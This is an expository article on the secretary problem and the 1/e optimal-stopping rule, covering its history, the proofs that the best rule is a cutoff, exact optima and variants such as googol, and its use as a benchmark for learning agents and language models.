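# The secretary problem and the 1/e stopping rule as a benchmark for learning agents

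## The problem, its rules and its use as a benchmark

The secretary problem is a puzzle from optimal stopping theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with when to stop looking and act. An employer interviews n applicants for a single job, one at a time and in random order. After each interview the employer must either hire the applicant or turn them away for good, without knowing how good the remaining applicants are. The aim is to hire the best of the n. The best strategy is to turn away roughly the first 37% of the applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone seen so far. This strategy succeeds about 37% of the time. Both figures approximate 1/e, where e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718.

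The puzzle is also called the marriage problem, the dowry problem and the best-choice problem. Mathematicians have worked on it since the 1950s, and psychologists have given it to volunteers since the 1960s to see how people play it. More recently, computer scientists have given it to neural networks and language models for much the same reason.

### The six conditions

The 37% figures belong to one exact version of the problem, and changes to the rules can move them a long way. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, pinned that version down in six conditions, which experimenters still use as the standard:

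1. There is one post to fill.
2. The employer knows the number of applicants, n, from the start.
3. The applicants arrive in random order, every order being equally likely.
4. The employer could rank all the applicants from best to worst without ties, but must decide using only the relative ranks of those interviewed so far.
5. The employer cannot call back an applicant after rejecting them.
6. Only the best will do. Hiring the best of the n pays 1, and hiring anyone else pays 0.

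The applicants arrive in random order, with every order equally likely, so the first few are a fair sample of the whole field and the best of them is a reasonable standard for judging the rest. If an adversary chose the order, the employer might learn nothing useful from the early applicants.

The ranks-only condition is easy to overlook. The employer learns that the seventh applicant is, say, third best of the seven so far, but never that this applicant scored 83 on a test, and so has no chance to work out whether 83 is a high score. This is the rank-only version of the problem, and the 1/e results refer to it. (An employer who sees scores, and knows the distribution they come from, can do a good deal better.)

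Without the ban on recall, the problem would be trivial, because the employer could interview everybody and then pick the favourite. Under the last condition, hiring the second-best applicant is no better than hiring the worst, although few real employers feel that way.

Ferguson's list also assumes that the chosen applicant accepts. Scientific American's *This Elegant Math Problem Helps You Find the Best Choice for Hiring* recounts how Michael Trick, now a dean at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar, was turned down when he applied the rule to marriage in his twenties. He had calculated that 37% of his dating years would be over at 26, and he proposed to the first woman after that whom he preferred to all the earlier ones.

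### A game with five applicants

In a small example, five applicants are numbered by true quality from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and arrive in the order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. The employer never sees these numbers and can only compare the applicants seen so far. The first applicant is automatically the best so far, so the employer learns nothing from this. The second is better than the first, the third is worse than both, the fourth is better than all three before, and the fifth ranks third among the five.

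A *record* is an applicant who is better than every earlier applicant. In this order, the first, second and fourth arrivals are records. An applicant who is not a record cannot be the best, because someone better came earlier, so a sensible employer considers accepting only records.

A *stopping rule* tells the employer, from what they have seen so far, whether to accept the present applicant or go on. One simple family of stopping rules matters more than any other here. A *cutoff rule* rejects the first r applicants whatever they are like and then accepts the next record; the number r is the *cutoff*. If no record turns up after the cutoff, the employer ends up with the last applicant and loses, because the best one was among those rejected at the start. (Authors count differently: Ferguson's r is the position of the first applicant the rule may accept, which is one more than the number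 rejected.)

The *win rate* is the share of games in which the employer accepts the best of all n applicants. Five applicants can arrive in 120 equally likely orders, so we can count each cutoff rule's wins exactly.

| Cutoff r | Accepted when the order is 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 | Wins in all 120 orders | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | applicant 4 (loss) | 24 | 20.0% |
| 1 | applicant 2 (loss) | 50 | 41.7% |
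| 2 | applicant 1 (win) | 52 | 43.3% |
| 3 | applicant 1 (win) | 42 | 35.0% |
| 4 | applicant 3 (loss) | 24 | 20.0% |

A cutoff of 2 is the best, and no other stopping rule of any kind beats it. It still loses in 68 of the 120 orders. In 48 of these, the best applicant is one of the first two, whom the rule always rejects. In the other 20, the rule accepts a record before the best applicant arrives. Rejecting more applicants at the start would reduce the second kind of loss but increase the first.

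Researchers who train machines by trial and error call the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does a *policy*. In the secretary problem, the only actions are to accept or reject, so a policy is a stopping rule. A *learning agent* is a person, a trained network or a language model whose stopping rule comes from experience rather than being programmed in. The rule may not be written down anywhere, so an experimenter has to infer it from the agent's choices.

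### The answer for any number of applicants

For large n, the best cutoff is close to n/e, and its win rate is close to 1/e, or 36.8%. A cutoff rule with r near n/e is the *1/e rule*. The main step in the proof is to compare the chance of winning by accepting a record now with the chance of winning by continuing.

The 1/e rule's win rate hardly depends on the number of options, which surprises most people. An employer who picks at random or takes the first applicant wins with probability 1/n. With 1,000 options, that is 0.1%, compared with almost 37% for the 1/e rule. Scientific American points out that the rule's win rate would be the same with a billion options.

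With few applicants, the best possible win rate is somewhat higher than 37%. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017) lists the exact values for up to 15 applicants, including 43.3% with five, 41.4% with seven, 39.9% with ten and 38.9% with fifteen. When the problem is used as a benchmark, an agent that wins 40% of its games with five applicants has therefore beaten 37% but is still below the optimum. The best cutoff for n applicants also has to be a whole number, so it can only approximate n/e. It is 3 for eight applicants, 4 for eleven and 7 for nineteen. These values follow from a theorem about the fractions that best approximate 1/e, which Sánchez Galán (2026) proved in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*.

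Computer scientists tend to state the result as a guarantee. An algorithm's *competitive ratio* is the share of the best possible value that it guarantees on every input or, when only the best option counts, its guaranteed chance of getting that option. Dütting, Lattanzi and colleagues (2020) use the second sense in *Secretaries with Advice*, where they give the 1/e rule a competitive ratio of 1/e. "Every input" here means every possible set of applicants, with the order still random. A cutoff rule uses only how applicants rank against each other, so its chance of picking the best one is the same whether that applicant is far better than the rest or only slightly better.

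### Where the problem came from

The problem spread by word of mouth for about a decade before it appeared in print. Ferguson collected recollections of this period. Merrill Flood remembered presenting it as the "fiancé problem" at a conference in January 1950, and Herbert Robbins remembered discussing it at Columbia University in 1953 and 1954. Frederick Mosteller heard it in 1955 from Andrew Gleason, who had heard it from someone else.

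The secretary problem appeared in print in February 1960, in Martin Gardner's *Mathematical Games* column in *Scientific American*. Gardner described a game called googol, which he attributed to two readers, Fox and Marnie. One player takes any number of slips of paper, writes a different positive number on each, and shuffles them face down. The numbers can range from small fractions to a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) or more. The other player turns the slips over one at a time and tries to stop at the largest number, with no going back to earlier slips. The March issue carried an outline of the solution by Moser and Pounder. Googol breaks the condition that the player sees only relative ranks, since the slips show actual numbers, chosen by an opponent who presumably wants the player to fail. Ferguson notes that the printed solution did not address this difference.

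Dennis Lindley seems to have been the first to solve the problem in a scientific journal, in 1961. He also extended it to employers who get some reward for hiring a good applicant who is not the best. In 1963 Eugene Dynkin treated the problem as part of a general theory of when to stop a random process, and showed that it is enough to look one stage ahead. Computer scientists, including Dütting and colleagues, often name Dynkin as the problem's originator, but it was already circulating before his work. In 1966 John Gilbert and Mosteller published the paper that most later work builds on. They let the employer make several choices, counted the second best as a win in one variant, and solved the variant in which the employer sees values from a known distribution.

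Ferguson also looked for earlier versions of the problem. In 1875 Arthur Cayley posed a lottery puzzle in which a player draws tickets one at a time, may stop at any point, and receives the amount on the last ticket drawn. Ferguson defines a secretary problem as one whose payoff depends only on relative ranks, so Cayley's puzzle doesn't qualify. Another candidate is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who lost his first wife in 1611 and spent nearly two years considering eleven women as a second. He married the fifth. With eleven applicants, the optimal rule is to reject the first four, so the fifth is the earliest he could have accepted under it. But Kepler didn't follow this rule. He met all eleven, and at one point friends persuaded him to go back to the fourth, who refused him because he had waited too long.

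### Why people who test learners use it

The secretary problem is useful as a benchmark partly because the best possible win rate is known exactly for each number of applicants. On most tasks, nobody knows how well an agent could do with the information it has, so a score of 60% may mean mediocre play or perfect play with bad luck. In the rank-only version with five applicants, no agent can win more than 43.3% of the time in the long run, so an agent that wins 30% is 13.3 percentage points below the optimum.

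The optimal rule is also short enough to recognise in a network's behaviour. In *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks*, Kong, Liaw and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on this problem and two others, and noted that all three have concise optimal algorithms. For many other decision problems, the optimum is available only as a large table of what to do in each situation, produced by a long backward calculation. If a network departs from such a table in some places, it is hard to tell what the network learned instead. With a cutoff rule, an experimenter can plot how often the network accepts a record at each position and see whether it refuses records up to some point and then starts accepting them.

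Dütting and colleagues call the secretary problem "one of the purest forms of decision making under uncertainty", and it does reduce a common difficulty to a simple form. An agent has to gather information about the field of applicants before it can tell a good one from a merely early one, but at some point it has to commit. Researchers call this the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. It is unusually severe here because an employer who rejects an applicant to learn from them can't hire them later, whereas someone trying out slot machines with unknown payouts can return to the best one.

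Small, artificial tasks also make it easier to diagnose why an agent fails to learn, as Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) argue for language models in *LatentGym*. An agent may fail to improve over a series of realistic tasks because there was nothing to learn, because it missed what there was, or because it noticed but failed to act on it. An experimenter who built the task knows what it contains and can tell these apart. Mittal and colleagues therefore assembled seven kinds of text game, including the secretary problem, and had models play many rounds in a row with a hidden regularity running through all of them. This regularity gives the agent information that Ferguson's conditions rule out, so the 1/e rule need not be the best strategy in such a series, and an agent that departs from it may be right to do so.

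Changing any condition of this benchmark may also change the best achievable success rate. Goldstein and colleagues accounted for this when they tested thousands of people online. They showed players actual values, to find out whether people learn a distribution through repeated play, and calculated the higher optimum that this allows. They kept the standard payoff, under which only choosing the best value counts. Their literature search had found over 2,000 papers on that payoff and fewer than 100 on the alternatives, so keeping it made their results comparable with the largest body of earlier work. They also disguised the task as a game against an evil dictator, so that players would be less likely to look up the solution. The problem's fame is presumably a bigger drawback in tests of language models, because the text they learn from can include the answer.

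An experimenter can test whether an agent wins as often as possible and whether it uses the optimal rule. Kong and colleagues wanted to compare their networks with the known algorithms "both in performance and in structure". In work on slot-machine problems, the psychologists Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2007) similarly distinguish decisions that are optimal in outcome from those that are optimal in process. They argue that process can be a less noisy measure, because an agent can always follow the right procedure, while its reward depends partly on luck. The same argument applies to the secretary problem, in which even a perfect player loses more often than not.

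In the five-applicant game, two rules with similar win rates often make different choices. A cutoff of 1 wins 41.7% of the time and a cutoff of 2 wins 43.3%, a gap so small that it takes thousands of games to detect reliably. But whenever the second applicant is a record, which happens in half of all games, the first rule accepts that applicant and the second continues. An experimenter who records an agent's choices as well as its wins can therefore tell which of the two rules the agent is following within a few dozen games.

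## Why the best rule rejects about n/e applicants first

Checking all 120 possible orders is enough to find the best cutoff for five applicants. Twenty applicants can arrive in more than two quintillion orders, so larger games need a mathematical argument instead. The argument starts with the employer's decision to accept a record applicant or continue to the next one.

### Why no rule beats the best cutoff rule

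Suppose the applicant in position k is a record, meaning the best so far. An employer who accepts this applicant wins if nobody better is still to come, that is, if the best of all n applicants is among the first k. The best applicant is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so the probability of winning is k/n. With 20 applicants, a record in position 5 is the best of all with probability 25%, and a record in position 15 with probability 75%.

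The alternative is to reject the record and play the rest of the game as well as possible. The value of going on, V(k), is the chance of winning this way after rejecting the first k applicants. It depends only on k, not on what the employer has seen so far, because a later applicant is a record if they beat the best of the earlier ones, whatever order those arrived in. After rejecting ten applicants, an employer who has met four records has the same chance of winning as one who has met only one. Feige (2021), in *The secretary problem*, uses this symmetry to rule out strategies that accept a record in a given position after one history and reject it after another.

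V(k) also never rises as k grows. An employer who has rejected k − 1 applicants can always reject the next one too, and is then in the same position as an employer who has rejected k. So V(k − 1) is at least as large as V(k).

The chance of winning by accepting a record at position k rises with k, while the chance of winning by continuing falls or stays level. Once accepting a record is the better choice, it remains so at every later position. The best strategy is therefore a cutoff rule, which rejects everyone up to some point and accepts the first record after it. This holds among all stopping rules, because the proof compares accepting with the best possible continuation of any kind.

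All of this depends on the applicants arriving in random order. Feige describes an adversary who picks a position at random and orders the applicants so that quality rises up to that position and falls afterwards. Each applicant up to the peak is then the best so far, so the employer cannot tell the peak from the applicants before it, and no strategy hires the best applicant with probability above 1/n.

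### Working backwards through 20 applicants

To find V(k), start at the end of the queue. After rejecting all n applicants the employer has lost, so V(n) = 0. Each earlier value follows from the one after it. The applicant in position k is a record with probability 1/k, because the best of the first k is equally likely to be in any of those k positions. If a record appears, the employer takes the better of the two options, and otherwise goes on:

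V(k − 1) = (1/k) × [the larger of k/n and V(k)] + ((k − 1)/k) × V(k)

With 20 applicants, V(19) is 1/20, the chance that the last applicant is the best. V(18) is then (1/19) × 0.95 + (18/19) × 0.05, or 0.097. Carrying on towards the front of the queue gives these figures:

| Position k of the record | Chance of winning by accepting | Chance of winning by going on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
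| 19 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 0.750 | 0.222 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.359 |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.373 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.382 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.384 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.384 |

The two columns cross between positions 7 and 8. At position 8, accepting wins with probability 0.400 and continuing wins with probability 0.382, so the employer should accept. At position 7, the probabilities are 0.350 for accepting and 0.384 for continuing, so the employer should continue. The best rule therefore rejects the first 7 applicants, which is close to 20/e, or about 7.36.

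Before position 7, the chance of winning by continuing stays at 0.384, because the employer would reject every applicant there, even the best so far. The win rate for the whole game is therefore also 0.384.

### The win rate of any cutoff

The backward calculation has to start afresh for every n. A direct formula for the win rate of a cutoff rule is more useful, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Call this win rate P(n,r), where r is the cutoff and is at least 1. (With r = 0 the rule takes the first applicant and wins with probability 1/n.)

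The rule can select the best applicant only if that applicant arrives after the cutoff, in some position j greater than r. The best applicant has probability 1/n of being in any given position.

The rule must also not have stopped before that applicant arrives. It stops earlier if any applicant between the cutoff and position j is a record. None of them is a record exactly when the best of the first j − 1 applicants is among the first r, whom the rule always rejects. The best of those j − 1 is equally likely to be in any of their positions, so the probability of this is r/(j − 1).

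Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up over every j from r + 1 to n gives

P(n,r) = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

For a cutoff of r ≥ 1, the probability of choosing the best of n applicants is r/n times the sum of 1/(j − 1) for j from r + 1 to n. With four applicants and a cutoff of 1, this is (1/4) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/24, or 45.8%. Random's *The Secretary Problem*, part of an online probability textbook, checks this by listing all 24 orders of the applicants. A cutoff of 1 wins in 11 of them, a cutoff of 2 in 10, and cutoffs of 0 and 3 in 6 each.

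The same reasoning explains why the win rate does not shrink towards zero as the number of applicants grows. Samuels (1993), in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, mentions a cruder rule that rejects the first half of the applicants. It wins whenever the second-best applicant is in the first half and the best is in the second. Each has probability about one half, so the rule wins at least a quarter of its games for any n. Its win rate is close to 35%, because it also wins some games in which both arrive in the second half.

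To find the best r, compare neighbouring cutoffs. Raising the cutoff from r − 1 to r changes the win rate by

(1/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) − 1]

Rejecting the first r applicants instead of the first r − 1 raises the win rate as long as the reciprocals from 1/r to 1/(n − 1) add up to more than 1. Their sum shrinks as r grows, so the win rate rises to a single peak and then falls. The best cutoff is the largest r for which the sum is at least 1. Lindley's 1961 solution already had this form (Kabaeva, Logachov and Yambartsev, 2025, *Bounds for the Success Probability in the Odds Theorem*). For 20 applicants, the reciprocals from 1/7 to 1/19 add up to 1.098 and those from 1/8 to 1/19 add up to 0.955, so the best cutoff is 7.

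An employer who accepts a record in position k wins with probability k/n. An employer who passes it over to take the next record wins with probability k/n times the sum of the reciprocals from 1/k to 1/(n − 1). Passing is therefore better exactly when that sum exceeds 1. So the employer only needs to compare accepting the current record with waiting for the next one, which is the one-stage look-ahead that Dynkin found in 1963.

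Two cutoffs can tie for best only when n is 2, as Sánchez Galán notes. A tie requires the sum to equal 1, and reciprocals of consecutive whole numbers never add up to a whole number unless the sum is the single term 1.

### Where 1/e comes from

When n is large, the sum in the brackets is close to the area under the curve 1/t between r and n, which is ln(n/r), where ln is the natural logarithm. Writing x for the fraction rejected, r/n, the win rate becomes

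x ln(1/x)

The slope of this curve is ln(1/x) − 1, which is zero when ln(1/x) = 1, at x = 1/e. The slope is positive for smaller x and negative for larger x, so the win rate peaks at x = 1/e, where it equals (1/e) × 1 = 1/e.

Ferguson admits that replacing a sum with an area "may seem a little loose". Samuels describes a version that needs no approximation. Infinitely many applicants arrive at random moments between time 0 and time 1, and the employer rejects everyone until time x. If the best applicant arrives at a later time z, the probability that the employer is still looking is x/z, the chance that the best of the earlier arrivals came before x. Adding this up over all z between x and 1 gives the probability of hiring the best applicant, which is exactly x ln(1/x).

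The accept-or-go-on comparison explains why the fraction to reject and the chance of winning are the same number. At the cutoff, the employer should be almost indifferent between accepting a record and rejecting it, so both options should have about the same chance of winning. Accepting wins with probability r/n, the fraction of applicants seen so far. Going on gives the employer the same chance of winning as at the start of the game, because the employer would have rejected everyone up to that point anyway.

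For finite n, the best win rate always lies between r/n and (r + 1)/n, where r is the number of applicants the best rule rejects at the start. With 20 applicants these limits are 0.35 and 0.40, and the win rate is 0.384. With 100 applicants they are 0.37 and 0.38, so the win rate and r/n differ by at most 0.01. In that case the 1/e rule rejects the first 37 applicants and wins 37.1% of games. It loses 37% because the best applicant is among those 37, and the remaining 25.9% because it accepts a record too early.

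### Exact optima

The table gives the best cutoff and its win rate for several numbers of applicants, taken from Random's exact calculations. The cutoffs in Random and Ferguson are one higher than those shown here. The last column is an approximation, explained below.

| Applicants n | n/e | Best cutoff r | Best win rate | 1/e + 0.316/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 1 | 0.458 | 0.447 |
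| 5 | 1.84 | 2 | 0.433 | 0.431 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 3 | 0.410 | 0.407 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 3 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 15 | 5.52 | 5 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
| 20 | 7.36 | 7 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| 50 | 18.39 | 18 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| 100 | 36.79 | 37 | 0.371 | 0.371 |

Every optimum in the table is above 1/e, which is 0.368, and the small games are well above it. The best win rate never rises as applicants are added, and Samuels gives an argument for this that comes down to a trick. An employer with n applicants can invent one more, rank the invented applicant below everyone else, slip them into the queue at a random place, and follow the best rule for n + 1. The best real applicant is still the best of the n + 1, so this employer wins at least as often as anyone can with n + 1 real applicants. The best rule for n must do at least as well. (It need not do strictly better: the optimum is 50% for both two and three applicants.)

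Grau Ribas and Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Second-Order Threshold and Value Asymptotics in Multiple-Stopping Secretary Problems*, proved that the best win rate with n applicants is 1/e + c/n plus an error of order 1/n², where c is (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 0.316. The excess over 1/e therefore roughly halves each time the number of applicants doubles. It is about 3 percentage points with ten applicants, 1.6 with 20 and 0.3 with 100. The theorem is about large n, but the last column shows that the approximation is already accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point at ten applicants.

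The table also shows that rounding n/e to the nearest whole number doesn't always give the best cutoff. For ten applicants it gives 4, but the best cutoff is 3, which wins slightly more often (39.87% of games versus 39.83%).

### Bruss's odds algorithm

Bruss (2000), in *Sum the Odds to One and Stop*, gave a shorter derivation of the same rule by solving a more general problem. In this problem, someone watches a series of independent events, each a success or a failure, and tries to stop on the last success.

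For example, a player tosses a die a fixed number of times and wants to announce the last six as it appears. The odds of a six on any toss are 1/5, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding these odds backwards from the final toss gives 1 after five tosses, so the best plan is to wait until five tosses remain and then announce the first six. This works about 40% of the time. Starting one toss earlier is equally good because the odds add up to exactly 1.

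The secretary problem has the same form because the best applicant is always the last record. Applicant k is a record with probability 1/k, and whether one applicant is a record is independent of whether any other is. If the fourth applicant is better than the first three, for instance, that reveals nothing about which of those three was the best. The odds that applicant k is a record are 1/k divided by (k − 1)/k, which is 1/(k − 1). From there the algorithm runs as follows:

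1. Start with the last applicant and write down the odds of a record, 1/(n − 1).
2. Move back one position at a time, adding each applicant's odds to the total.
3. Stop as soon as the total reaches or passes 1. The position where this happens is the first at which the employer should accept a record.
4. Multiply the total by the chance that no record occurs from that position to the end. The result is the win rate.

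With ten applicants, the calculation takes seven steps.

| Position | Odds of a record | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 1/7 | 0.379 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 0.546 |
| 6 | 1/5 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1.329 |

The total passes 1 at position 4, so the employer rejects three applicants. With probability 3/10, the best applicant is among those three and there is no record from position 4 onwards. The win rate is 0.3 × 1.329 = 0.399, as in the table of optima. At position 5 the total was 0.996, just below 1, so cutoffs of 3 and 4 perform almost equally well.

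Suppose the employer rejects the first k applicants and accepts the next record. This wins only if exactly one record remains. If none remains, there is nobody to accept, and if two or more remain, the employer takes one that is not the last. For independent events, the chance of exactly one success equals the chance of no successes multiplied by the sum of the odds, because turning a single failure into a success multiplies the probability by that event's odds. Bruss shows that rejecting one more applicant raises the chance of winning only if the odds of all the applicants after that one add up to more than 1. This sum shrinks as the employer moves along the queue, so rejecting another applicant helps up to a certain point and never after it. Changing the waiting time based on the records so far cannot help, since they carry no information about later ones.

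This proof also gives another explanation of where e comes from. In a long queue, each late applicant has only a small chance of being a record, and the number of records still to come approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of many unlikely, independent events. If the average number to come is m, the chance of exactly one is m times e to the power −m. This is largest when m = 1, where it equals 1/e. So the employer should begin accepting when, on average, one more record is still to come. (This is the curve x ln(1/x) again, with m = ln(1/x).)

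1/e turns up in many kinds of stopping problems whenever the individual odds are small and their total is close to 1, so Bruss concludes that it has little to do with ranking applicants. The independence of records had long been familiar, but as far as Bruss knows, he was the first to use it to solve the secretary problem, in 1984. By his own account, he did not see the more general result at the time.

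The algorithm can handle some changes to the game with little extra work. In one version, which Bruss takes from Hsiau and Yang, the employer sees applicants in groups and may choose anyone in the present group before moving on. The odds that a group contains a new record are its size divided by the number of applicants in all earlier groups. If 20 applicants come in four groups of five, these odds, from the last group backwards, are 5/15, 5/10 and 5/5. Their running total passes 1 at the second group, so the employer rejects everyone in the first group. The win rate is (5/20) × 1.833, or 45.8%, compared with 38.4% when the same 20 arrive one at a time. This equals the best possible win rate with four single applicants, because only the best member of each group matters.

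In *A Note on Bounds for the Odds Theorem of Optimal Stopping*, Bruss (2003) later proved that the best win rate is strictly above 1/e whenever the odds add up to at least 1. In the secretary problem, the second applicant's odds alone are 1, so the best win rate stays above 1/e in every finite game with two or more applicants, however large.

Kabaeva and colleagues tightened this lower bound by using the position where the algorithm stops. Given only that there are 20 events and that the algorithm stops at position 8, their bound guarantees a win rate of at least 38.2%, while the true value for the secretary problem is 38.4%. An earlier bound by Allaart and Islas, which uses only the number of events, guarantees 37.7%. These bounds apply to any list of independent events, so they are mainly useful where the exact probabilities are hard to work out, unlike in the secretary problem, where the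 formula gives the exact win rate.

### Exact cutoffs and the best fractions for 1/e

The best cutoff is a whole number near n/e, and for certain values of n number theory identifies it exactly. Any irrational number can be written as a continued fraction, a nest of fractions inside fractions. For 1/e it begins

1/(2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …))))))

Cutting off the nested fraction at successive levels gives ordinary fractions called convergents, which approximate the number unusually well for the size of their denominators. After 1/2, the convergents of 1/e are 1/3, 3/8, 4/11, 7/19, 32/87, 39/106, 71/193, 465/1264 and so on. Julian Havil noticed that the numerator seems to be the optimal cutoff when the denominator is the number of applicants. With 87 applicants, for example, the best rule rejects the first 32. In *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number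 of candidates*, Bayón and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern by computer in a related problem and described both cases as open.

In June 2026 Sánchez Galán proved Havil's observation that if p/q is a convergent of 1/e and q is at least 3, the best cutoff for q applicants is exactly p.

The proof uses the test from earlier in this section, which requires the reciprocals from 1/p to 1/(q − 1) to add up to more than 1 and those from 1/(p + 1) to 1/(q − 1) to add up to less than 1. Sánchez Galán replaces each reciprocal with a slightly larger or smaller logarithm, chosen so that neighbouring terms cancel and only the two ends of the sum remain. Both conditions then hold whenever q/e − p lies between about −0.21 and 0.58. For a convergent p/q with q of at least 3, this difference is always within 1/8 of zero, so both conditions hold.

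That step doesn't require p/q to be a convergent, so the same window also determines the cutoff for most other numbers of applicants. For 20 applicants and a cutoff of 7, the difference is 0.36, which is inside the window. For 10 applicants, the difference is 0.68 with a cutoff of 3 and −0.32 with a cutoff of 4. Both are outside the window, so choosing between them requires the exact sum.

Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Asymptotic Rounding Laws for Optimal Thresholds in Secretary Problems*, shows that the best cutoff is n/e + 1/2 − 1/(2e), or about n/e + 0.316, rounded down, for all but a vanishing share of n. For ten applicants, this gives 3.995 before rounding, so the cutoff is 3. Over all n, the best cutoff is n/e rounded up about 32% of the time and rounded down about 68% of the time.

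The second paper also links the best cutoff to derangements, which are rearrangements of a set of objects that leave none in its original place. The number of derangements of m objects is extremely close to m!/e. Sánchez Galán proved that for every large enough m, the best cutoff for m! applicants is exactly the number of derangements of m objects. Five objects have 44 derangements, and the best cutoff for 5! = 120 applicants is also 44.

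The link with convergents changes in some variants. If the number of applicants is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean q, the best cutoff for large convergents p/q is p − 1. Grau Ribas and Sánchez Galán studied employers who may make several choices and win if any of them is the best applicant. The best rule in that case has a separate cutoff for each number of choices remaining, and each cutoff approaches its own fixed fraction of n. Large convergents of that fraction still give the exact cutoff when up to eleven choices remain, but with twelve the cutoff is one lower than the value the convergent gives.

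## What the agent is allowed to see

The 1/e limit applies to an employer who sees only how applicants rank against each other. An employer who sees numerical scores and knows the distribution they come from can choose the best applicant about 58% of the time, even when the number of applicants is very large. In several intermediate cases, the employer sees scores but knows little about their distribution, and in some of these the limit is still 1/e.

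### The game of googol

In googol, the game from Martin Gardner's column, the player tries to stop at the largest of n numbers that an opponent has written on slips of paper. The player can always ignore the numbers and use the best cutoff rule, which wins 38.4% of games with 20 slips. Ferguson asked whether a player who reads the numbers can guarantee more than that.

Seeing the numbers can help the player, because the opponent has to choose them somehow. An opponent who always writes 1 to 20 loses every game to a player who waits for the 20. An opponent who draws each number independently from a fixed distribution does better, but a player who learns the distribution can still win at least 58% of the time. The opponent therefore has to make the numbers depend on one another, so that the player can infer little about the rest from those already seen.

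Ferguson's opponent first draws an upper limit θ at random, then draws all n numbers uniformly between 0 and θ. The limit comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that θ exceeds t is t^(−α) for any t above 1. The opponent picks a small positive α, which makes the limit extremely unpredictable. With α = 0.1, half of all limits are above 1,024 and a tenth are above ten billion.

Now suppose the player has turned over j slips, and the largest number so far, m, is above 1. By Bayes' rule, θ now follows a Pareto distribution that starts at m and has exponent α + j. For any given θ, the other n − j numbers all fall below m with probability (m/θ) to the power n − j. Averaging this over the possible values of θ gives

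chance that m is the largest of all n = (α + j)/(α + n)

The formula doesn't depend on m. A large m might be close to the limit, or it might mean that the limit is high, and the two effects cancel exactly. With 20 slips and α = 0.1, a record on the eighth slip is the largest of all with probability 0.403, whether the number on it is 3 or 3 million, compared with 0.400 from ranks alone. Even a player who knows the opponent's whole procedure can win at most 38.9% of these games, and the opponent can bring this maximum as close to 38.4% as they like by making α smaller.

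In "Who Solved the Secretary Problem?", Ferguson searched the literature and concluded that nobody had, because nobody had solved googol as a two-person game. He then supplied this proof. Hill and Krengel (1992) extended it to a player who knows only an upper bound on the number of slips.

Ferguson's opponent only gets arbitrarily close to making the numbers useless. Samuels explains why no opponent can make them completely useless with two slips. The player picks some number x within the range the opponent might use, keeps the first slip if it is above x, and otherwise takes the second. The player always wins if x falls between the two numbers and wins half the time otherwise. If c is the chance that x falls between them, the win rate is (1 + c)/2, which is more than the 50% that ranks alone allow. Silverman and Nadas found in 1991 that an opponent with three slips can make the numbers completely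 useless, although many people had expected the two-slip result to hold for longer games. Gnedin's *A Solution to the Game of Googol* (1994) constructs such a strategy for every number of slips above two.

### Independent draws from one unknown distribution

Few employers face an opponent like Ferguson's. More often, the scores are independent draws from a single distribution that the employer doesn't know. Correa, Dütting and colleagues proved in *Prophet Inequalities for I.I.D. Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* that learning about the distribution from the early scores cannot improve the guarantee, even though those scores are a fair sample of the later ones.

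Besides its win rate, a stopping rule can be measured by the share of the expected maximum it guarantees. The expected maximum is the average score of a "prophet" who sees every score in advance and always takes the highest. The 1/e rule guarantees at least 1/e of the expected maximum, because it picks the highest score with probability at least 1/e for any set of scores, and whatever it picks the rest of the time is worth at least zero.

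For any stopping rule and a large enough number of applicants, there is some distribution on which the rule gets barely more than 1/e of the expected maximum, so no rule can guarantee a higher fraction.

The first step of the proof finds a set of numbers whose exact values barely affect the rule's decisions. With two applicants, the only relevant quantity is p(x), the probability that the rule accepts a first score of x. The infinite sequence p(1), p(2), p(3), ... lies between 0 and 1, so infinitely many of its terms must be close to some value q. If the scores come only from the corresponding whole numbers, the rule accepts the first applicant with probability close to q, whatever the score. For more applicants, the proof sorts every group of scores into one of finitely many classes, according to how likely the rule is to accept the group's highest score when it arrives last. Ramsey's theorem,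 a result in combinatorics, then guarantees an infinite set of numbers whose groups all fall into the same class.

The second step builds a distribution from that set. With 100 applicants, it consists of a million ordinary scores and one jackpot at least a million times larger than any of them. Each applicant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the jackpot, so a jackpot appears in about one game in a hundred. These games account for nearly all of the expected maximum, so the rule's result depends almost entirely on whether it accepts the jackpot when there is one. In those games, the jackpot is the best of 100 applicants in random order. The rule ignores the applicants' scores and uses only their ranks, so it accepts the jackpot with probability at most close to 1/e.

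The best guarantee is the same whether or not the agent sees scores. Nourmohammadi, Cao and colleagues find this surprising in *Ordinal Secretaries with Advice* (2026), but it is less surprising given that the proof constructs a bad distribution for each rule. The theorem limits what a rule can guarantee across all distributions. An employer with a decent idea of how the scores are distributed can do much better than 1/e if that idea is right.

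### A known family with unknown parameters

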